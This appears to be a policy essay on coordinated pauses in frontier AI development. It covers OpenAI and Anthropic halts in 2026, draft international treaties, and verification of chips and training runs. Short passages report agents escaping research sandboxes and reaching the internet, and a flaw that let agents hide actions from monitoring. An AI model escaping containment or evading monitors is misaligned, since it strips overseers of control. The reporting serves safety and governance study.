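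OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a broader stoppage than the two-week pause that made the headlines. OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that could execute code or reach the internet, then let this work resume case by case. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for more secure environments. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

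OpenAI's new monitoring rules included a small automatic pause. When the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Because they can act without proof of a violation, the rule avoids a difficulty the naval powers faced in 1938. Those powers could not prove that Japan, which was outside their treaty, was building ships over the limits, and they eventually raised the limits without proof.

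OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning and internal inference 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

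OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's head of safety systems said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model follows what people want, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

### Anthropic's halts and delays

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI announced its August pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant only that it did not need to stop frontier training in general.

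Anthropic's larger step came on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

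To address recursive self-improvement, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* took the gap as a sign of the competitive pressure on Anthropic. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment and said the company might lengthen it.

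### Agreement without coordination

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

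It probably helped with that. But in the two generals problem, the generals also know that they both want to attack together, and they lack common knowledge of when the other will move. The signatories asked for tools that did not yet exist and did not commit any company to stopping.

In September, Amodei went further in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with roughly an employee's access), that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic adopted the first proposal on its own. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and supported the evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. OpenAI stopped training eight days after the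 essay appeared, but it did so because of an incident.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei sees the accord as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. None of these measures requires a company to stop when another does.

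OpenAI said two months later that it still did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). By then the companies had been agreeing in public for months. If OpenAI did not know what precautions its rivals were taking, it could hardly have been stopping because they had stopped.

The timing of the announcements made matters worse. OpenAI disclosed both of its pauses after they had begun, and Anthropic did the same with its pretraining delay. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. If a rival had stopped in late September because OpenAI had, it would have been pausing alone for those three weeks without knowing it.

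It is also unclear what Anthropic would do if everyone else stopped. In June it expected to slow or temporarily stop if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He may want a slower pace without a complete halt, but a competitor would have reason to ask whether it could rely on Anthropic to stop.

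### What Google, Meta and xAI did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models, bringing out four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow this kind of self-improvement.

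PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta with OpenAI in August. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. But he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's September call to slow down (Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA*, 2026). His company had released Grok 4.6 a month earlier, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run (9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026).

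In early November, The Tribune cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both continued to release advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

Since July, Google and Meta have also reported models under test doing things their developers had not planned or had prohibited, according to Daily Sabah. The four companies had no shared trigger for a pause, so each decided for itself how serious its own incidents were. A joint agreement could have made such an incident at any one of them a reason for all four to stop and check.

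### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, measured the delay differently. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it estimated how long each of Anthropic's measures, and the longer wait Amodei recommends, would delay dangerous capabilities. Its milestones include an AI that fully automates AI research and, later, one that can do nearly all white-collar work. In the table, "takeoff" means the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

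| Measure | Assumption | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for automated AI research, about 4 weeks for white-collar work |
| 60–90 day wait | Begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement | About 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

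Anthropic probably recovers most of the six weeks, and the delay could shrink to two or three days, because its researchers are still working and a run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November. A waiting period, by contrast, recurs with every new model and slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next, so even a 14-day wait can cause a total delay of more than 14 days.

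Lifland attaches several caveats. The figures for the longer wait are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on generous assumptions. He thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The 14-day figures also depend on Anthropic continuing what is so far an experiment, and the wait doesn't slow a rival that doesn't observe it. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, so he was already likely to find six weeks too short.

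The two assessments are compatible because Amodei was describing how the delay could hurt Anthropic, while Lifland was estimating how long it would hold back dangerous AI. Neither figure reflects how Anthropic uses the time. Global News reported that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay. If some of those issues would have let someone steal the next model, the delay was more valuable than the two or three days suggest.

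Lifland also sees the 14-day wait as useful practice. A company that waits after every new model gets used to working without it, and nobody takes the wait as a sign of trouble. The State Department's reviewers wanted to make evacuation planning routine for the same reason.

### Can anyone check a delay?

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell whether it would otherwise have begun pretraining in November. The date was an internal plan, and a company whose training run was late for other reasons could present the delay as caution. In 1961 other countries could detect an atmospheric nuclear test from far away, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are training.

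Amodei admitted a version of this problem in his September essay. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes embedded evaluators to address this. Later that month, 22 scientists and other experts, including Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, also urged governments to place auditors inside frontier AI companies, according to PYMNTS.

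So far the evaluators have seen a lot, but not what a rival would most need to know about a pause. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself. A competitor would find that estimate useful, but METR published it before Anthropic announced its delay, and it concerns the speed of progress, not the training schedule.

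METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times.

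An evaluator would need to see what a company's chips were running, and be free to tell outsiders when that changed, to vouch for a pause. METR has now examined both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is closer to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 than anything that existed then. But neither company has promised to stop if METR finds a fault at the other.

### Would common rules protect the leaders?

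Both companies say they want rules that apply to everyone, which has led to accusations that they want to protect their position. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules for companies with many lawyers would let the leading companies write the terms and shut out their competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

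OpenAI responds that it wants a competitive ecosystem, not a race with a single winner. It had already argued in 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, that companies and open-source projects working below a significant capability threshold should be free of licences and audits. Amodei's proposals are likewise for frontier AI. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and says that obeying the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that mainly wanted regulation to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

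A threshold protects small start-ups, but it doesn't help a challenger that is about to reach the frontier. The established companies can spread the cost of tests, audits and evaluators over much larger revenues. A waiting period favors the challenger if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's does, because it delays the leader but not a company that is catching up.

Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to keep officials from blocking a model arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so weak, but he would still prefer the government to make them.

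### Would a shared plan have helped?

Each company's fallback was its freedom to restart whenever it chose, which worked well for the company that had paused. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their staff and computers busy with other work, whereas the United States had let its test site decay before 1961. OpenAI resumed training within 11 days. The freedom to restart made a short pause practical, but it gave nobody else a reason to join.

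OpenAI said its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". The immediate harm to Anthropic is less obvious. Its shares, listed only on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, WPXI reported. Investors evidently did not panic, though one day's trading in a newly listed company proves little.

Both companies were willing to pause briefly on their own, and both say that the lack of common rules puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. They look like parties in an assurance game that can tolerate a small loss but not a large one. A shared plan might have persuaded them to pause for longer, particularly if the same evaluator had told each of them when the other restarted. It is less clear what such a plan would have offered Google or Meta, which showed little sign of wanting a joint pause, and any pause that left them out would have had to be short.

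Some improvements did not require the two companies to agree. For example, OpenAI could have warned anyone who had stopped with it by announcing on 30 September that it would resume training the next day.

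## Draft international agreements to limit AI and their provisions for failure

A treaty could oblige governments to stop every AI developer in their territory, including companies like Google and Meta that showed little interest in a joint pause. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, but none is in force. The drafts include provisions for failure, but nobody has tested whether they would work.

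### A treaty that is hard to leave

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at every mental task) until somebody knows how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council.

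The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so developers have already exceeded the limit. Owners would have to keep a cluster in a monitored facility if it was more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which has been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year.

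Article XV allows a state to withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, a condition similar to that in the 1963 test ban treaty. The state must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or permanently disable them, under supervision, so that it poses no threat after leaving. The Washington treaty had a longer notice period but placed no such demands on a departing state's navy.

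A state that withdrew from the agreement would still be subject to Article XII, which allows "protective actions" against anyone developing superintelligence. These include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit terms go further than any they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires only 90 days' notice. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that one departure might set off a race. A state that has given up its chips also gives the others less reason to attack it. Their main historical example is North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The UN imposed sanctions even though North Korea had left, but they did not end its nuclear programme.

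A government that wanted to build superintelligence would have little use for this exit, because it would lose the chips it needed and the others could still attack it. It might do better to expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Article XV mainly suits a government that is tired of the burdens of membership and doesn't mind giving up large-scale AI. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, but left them out of the draft.

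### Inspections and attacks

As written, the draft requires less agreement to attack a suspicious site than to inspect it. A challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. But a single party may take protective action on credible evidence of a violation, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

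Because the rules require only credible evidence, nobody would need the kind of proof that the naval powers lacked in 1938. But a mistaken air strike would do far more harm than an unnecessary rise in tonnage. The evidence might often be better than the rules require, because American and Chinese intelligence agencies would run their own checks and blocking an inspection would look suspicious. It would still be safer to let either country demand an inspection before anyone used force.

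The threat works only if someone would carry it out, as in Gan's model of an AI pause. That is plausible against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to be willing to act, but if the leaders on both sides understood it, neither side would be likely to withdraw.

They also cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But those strikes left inspectors unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. A trained AI model would be even easier to lose track of, because it is a computer file.

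### Four months' notice

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a much looser agreement. He assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computation used to train an AI, and that they have no way to switch off each other's chips. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

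The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before committing to any limits. Finke's version imposes the limits at once and postpones the decision on how to lift them. This should make the agreement easier to sign, since nobody has to agree in advance on what counts as safe. But a government that wanted to resume could reject every set of conditions and refuse an extension, and the cap would then presumably lapse. Finke recognises that developers who expect a fixed term to end can spend the remaining time preparing for its end.

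A state could also leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to respond before that country overtook them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier data centre in about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. Nearly three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in a 2010 study require longer notice.

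The departing state needs a notice period of no more than four months, and two would be safer, particularly if it discovered the rival's building site late. The remaining members would want a longer period, because the notice is their warning. Finke's scenario does not show this conflict, since the threat comes from outside and affects all the members.

If no outsider could reach the frontier, Finke would omit the right to withdraw, partly because of the relative success of the Washington treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent, since it included such a right and ended when Japan used it.

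### A member that prepares in secret

Suppose a member decides to leave but waits a year to give notice. Finke's cap covers training runs, so during that year the member can buy chips, build data centres to run existing models, and improve its methods in small experiments. None of this breaks the agreement, so the member has to hide only its purpose. Four months after giving notice, it can lawfully start a very large training run.

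Another member with spare data centres could start on the same day, but without the year of preparation. A member that had to build them would need to match the fastest construction on record to be ready in time. If it needed 12 months, it would start eight months late. Four months' notice therefore protects a country that is already prepared much more than one that trusted the agreement and let its readiness decline, as the United States did with its nuclear test site before 1961.

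A less scrupulous member might train in secret before giving notice. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well others could detect this. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A gigawatt site draws a hundred times as much power and would be very hard to hide. The chips themselves are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and found those housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

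Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed for dangerous training falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. A summary of their work, *Is a pause enforceable?*, estimates that detection fails below roughly 10,000 H100s if nobody is actively concealing them, and at a higher number if somebody is. The MIRI draft sets its limit far lower, at 16 H100s, so it relies heavily on owners' declarations, sales records and whistleblowers to find clusters that would otherwise be too small to detect.

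A party could also cheat by connecting many small sites over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a loophole of this kind in the draft, where it is much easier to fix than in a signed agreement. The paper closes it by also limiting the memory in an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, which MIRI estimates would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times as many sites.

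Two notice periods would address Finke's problem better than one. A member responding to a confirmed outside project could leave at short notice, or the members could raise the cap for everyone, as the escalator clause of 1930 did for cruisers. A member leaving for any other reason would have to wait at least a year, long enough for the others to build.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

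In the AI Futures Project's plan, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, to buy time and show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a treaty for an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. Lifland wants a treaty because the American lead is too short to provide the years of slowdown he thinks necessary.

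| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more | Until a deal, or until talks fail |
| Way out | 12 months' notice | 4 months' notice | Talks fail and China seems set on racing |
| Position afterwards | No large chip clusters, and still open to attack | Free of the cap | Slow development, just fast enough not to lose |

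Announcing the last step could weaken the first, because China has less to fear from a breakdown if it expects the United States to resume slowly and carefully rather than race. In the assurance game, making a general breakdown more tolerable raises the threshold for cooperating. China could also keep training while it negotiated, so that each month of talks reduced the American lead. Japan and Iran both benefited from delay at times, and the AI Futures plan, as Lifland summarises it, sets no deadline for the talks.

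But keeping the last step secret would hardly help. Chinese leaders would expect the United States to resume anyway, and few American politicians would support a pause with no way to resume. A promise never to resume would be worse, because China could then take the lead by refusing a deal.

The announcement itself therefore probably does little damage. The difficulty is that a slow restart, though safer for everyone, is a weaker deterrent. Slowing China down by other means might restore some of the deterrent, but starting during the talks could make the American offer look insincere. The United States could limit the harm from stalling by making the pause renewable, for example every two months, and renewing it only if China had verifiably halted its own largest training runs.

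### Detection and breakout time

Any of these plans is more stable if a cheat gains little before the others notice. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put this into a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them, and winning an AI race is worth more. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe that the race causes. Complying is the better choice as long as

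value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating pays only if it gives more than a 74% chance of winning. The result is sensitive to the inputs:

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Cheating pays above this chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
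| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Quick detection keeps a cheating country's chance of winning close to 50%, because the other side can restart almost immediately. If detection is slow, the cheating country can build a lead. In the third row, even a small lead makes cheating worthwhile, so a country that badly wants to win needs much closer watching. The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable. Aarne and Petrie point out that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing less frightening than it is in the model.

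One paper examines a proposed security processor on each AI chip. In one version, the processor would only report what the chip was doing. Either side could then restart training quickly if the other cheated, but this also means the agreement could collapse suddenly. In a stricter version, the chips would block forbidden training, and neither side could change the rules alone. That would prevent a sudden exit, but a country that found a way around the restrictions might get far ahead while its rival's chips were still locked.

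Detection also has to be quick compared with the breakout time. A complaint under the Iran deal took about 65 days, well within the intended breakout time of a year. The MIRI draft has much shorter deadlines. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Once the council approves an inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

Even this may be too slow to stop a run that breaks the limit. By a rough calculation, 10,000 H100s working at half their rated speed would pass 10²⁴ operations in just over two days. The limit is deliberately low, so a run that passes it would not necessarily produce superintelligence. The gap between the limit and real danger provides time to respond, but nobody knows how large that gap is.

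Some advocates of a pause would therefore set the limit by breakout time, as the Iran deal did, aiming for two or three years in the hope that the true figure was at least one. This is harder for AI than for uranium, because recursive self-improvement could make the last stage of development the fastest. If today's best models are already less than two years from the danger point, the parties might have to delete them. That would make a pause safer, but the leading country would lose much of its lead, and nobody could recall the models that developers have already released for download.

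Scher and colleagues considered a more drastic way to lengthen breakout time, which was to dismantle all AI chips and the factories that make them. A party that cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers rejected this option because it would stop people from using existing AI, and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips. Their draft instead lets the Executive Council limit annual chip production, so that no member could stockpile chips for a quick start after leaving.

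### If only the United States slows down

A country can safely pause first only if its rivals would take a long time to catch up. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American work. Chinese developers train models on the answers of stronger ones (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training material more cheaply a few months after the Americans do.

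The estimate of the current gap relies mainly on Epoch AI, which compares public release dates and finds an average lag of about seven months. American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, so ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is about two months longer.

The larger figure starts from work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, and ChinaTalk adds a little for the other ways Chinese developers catch up by following the leaders. Subtracting 6.5 from 13 gives roughly the gap that Epoch AI observes, which is encouraging. But evidence on distillation is scarce, and the calculation assumes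 that Chinese developers don't use their chips much more efficiently than American developers do.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap between American and Chinese AI at three to six months, which the analyst Saif Khan thinks could almost double without distillation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the gap could grow to nine months now that the United States has tightened the rules on renting chips and American companies have made distillation harder.

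If Chinese progress depends this much on American progress, slowing American progress would also slow China's. In ChinaTalk's example, American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries might hardly change. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to do AI research, would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

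These conclusions apply only to slowing down. If American companies stopped entirely, Chinese developers could still learn from everything already released and then continue on their own, more slowly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a complete American pause. The talks in the AI Futures plan would have to make progress within that time, whereas test ban talks took almost five years to produce a treaty.

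It is also unclear what "losing to China" means. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". ChinaTalk starts from a similar gap and concludes that there is room to slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough. If no lead is ever enough, an American government could always find a reason to resume, and China would have little reason to rely on the pause.

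### Can a pause survive distrust?

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that a pause requires each country to give up an advantage now on faith that its rivals are doing the same, and that it "fails the moment one suspects defection". He thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for writing rules but a poor one for enforcing them, because inspectors can examine a centrifuge plant, while the data, talent and computing power behind AI are spread across the world economy.

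Amir is right that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a freeze it could not check, but he overstates both halves of the argument. Suspicion ends a pause only when it pushes a party below its assurance threshold, and verification is meant to prevent that. The supply of AI chips is also unusually concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips. His objection becomes stronger as training gets more efficient, because cheating then takes fewer chips and more people can do it with the chips already in circulation.

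He prefers rules that benefit each country whatever the others do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping a direct line open between rival governments in a crisis. Such rules hardly need a fallback plan, but they would not slow the development of more capable AI.

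## How AI commitments differ from military and diplomatic ones

The five military and diplomatic agreements in the earlier sections all ran into serious trouble, so they can't show how often such agreements fail or whether their terms usually help. Researchers who study large numbers of ceasefires and treaties have some answers, but nearly all of those answers concern states and armed groups.

### Ceasefires with and without monitors

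A ceasefire closely resembles a coordinated pause, because each side stops shooting on condition that the other does. In *Interstate Peacekeeping*, Fortna (2004) counted 48 ceasefires between pairs of warring states from 1946 to 1997. After 21 of them, the same two states were at war again before 1998.

Fortna found that the presence of peacekeepers cut the risk of a new war at any given time by more than 85%, after controlling for how decisively each war ended, how often the two states had clashed before, the balance of power and several other factors. If the risk without peacekeepers were 10% a year, an 85% cut would lower it to 1.5% and raise the chance of ten years of peace from 35% to 86%. Without these controls, peacekeepers appear to make things worse, because they tend to go where a war has ended in a draw, and draws are fragile. War resumed in over half of the cases where international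 monitors or troops were present, and in only a fifth of the cases without them.

Unarmed monitors reduced the risk by 85% and armed forces by 90%, and the size of a mission made no measurable difference. This suggests that peacekeepers work more by providing information than by threatening force. According to Fortna, monitors could make a surprise attack harder to prepare and identify who started a skirmish. They could also give a government somewhere to complain, so it can respond to a minor violation without shooting back. Accepting monitors signals good intentions, and expelling them signals bad ones, as in Sinai in 1967.

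This is fairly encouraging for AI, where evaluators such as METR have no enforcement power either. A company that suspected a rival of training in secret could report its suspicion to a shared evaluator before restarting its own work, but no evaluator currently takes such reports.

The 85% figure calls for some caution, however, partly because 19 of the 48 ceasefires come from the Arab-Israeli wars. Fortna also could not find a factor that predicted where peacekeepers went but had no bearing on whether peace lasted. Such a factor would have let her separate the effect of peacekeepers more cleanly from the effect of where they were sent. Governments that privately want peace may both admit monitors and keep the peace, and no control variable measures what they privately want. Two earlier studies that she reviews found that UN involvement had no effect on whether conflict recurred, although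 they counted resolutions and fact-finding as well as peacekeeping.

Fortna's *Scraps of Paper* (2003) found that stronger ceasefire agreements lasted longer. Demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outsiders, peacekeeping and joint commissions for disputes all mattered. According to her *Peace Time* (2018), states put more work into keeping the peace after the hardest wars, which should make strong agreements look less effective than they are. This counts against the objection that states write strong agreements when they already mean to keep them. Sinai fits her findings better than its ending suggests, since a buffer zone and a small UN force coincided with ten fairly quiet years.

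Ceasefires in civil wars are far more common. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,202 of them in 109 conflicts between 1989 and 2020, ranging from verbal arrangements to detailed written agreements. That is about 20 per conflict, so a single ceasefire rarely ends a war, and its collapse rarely prevents another. The dataset includes unilateral ceasefires, which are the closest match to the separate pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

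These numbers don't show what makes a ceasefire last, and the timing of ceasefires isn't random. Clayton, Nygård and colleagues argue in *Costs and Cover* (2022) that parties are more likely to accept a ceasefire when violence is intense. Fighting that has just peaked may ease no matter what the parties sign. It may also move to groups and places that the ceasefire doesn't cover.

### How treaties let their members leave

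In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. In her chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, she reports that 70% include a right to withdraw and 19% an escape clause. Only 13 agreements have neither, and no time limit either. An AI treaty of unlimited duration that disarmed any party that left would therefore be an outlier, as the researchers who drafted one admit.

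Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring, which ranges from self-reporting to checks by an outside body. Disarmament agreements are stricter, and 63% of them formally involve an intergovernmental organisation, compared with under a quarter of other security agreements. Koremenos argues that states choose terms to fit the problem they face. When they worry that their partners will cheat, they tend to delegate monitoring or dispute resolution to a third party. By that reasoning, AI companies' policies, which rely mostly on self-reporting, are designed for a much easier problem than the one they face.

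*(Re)discovering the continent*, the book's opening chapter, also argues that when states are very unsure how an agreement will turn out, they often won't join without a time limit. The main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The superpowers and the non-nuclear states fought hard over its duration until the superpowers gave way and accepted an initial term of 25 years. This is a reason to prefer Finke's five-year agreement on AI to a permanent one.

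Koremenos's evidence covers what states write into their agreements, and it cannot show what would have happened under different terms. The sample includes only agreements that came into force, so it omits talks that collapsed over the exit terms. How often parties use a clause is also hard to treat as a measure of its value, since a clause that deters well may never be used.

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the usual theory of notice periods. A right to leave makes joining safer, and a long notice period makes it harder for the others to leave suddenly for their own advantage. Notice can also give a party time to reconsider. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT and changed its mind before the notice ran out, though it did leave ten years later.

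### A moratorium that ended on schedule

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, and some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

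At the meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, but ruled out the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the NIH replaced these interim rules with its own guidelines, which researchers had to follow to keep their grants. Berg later recalled that everyone had observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it.

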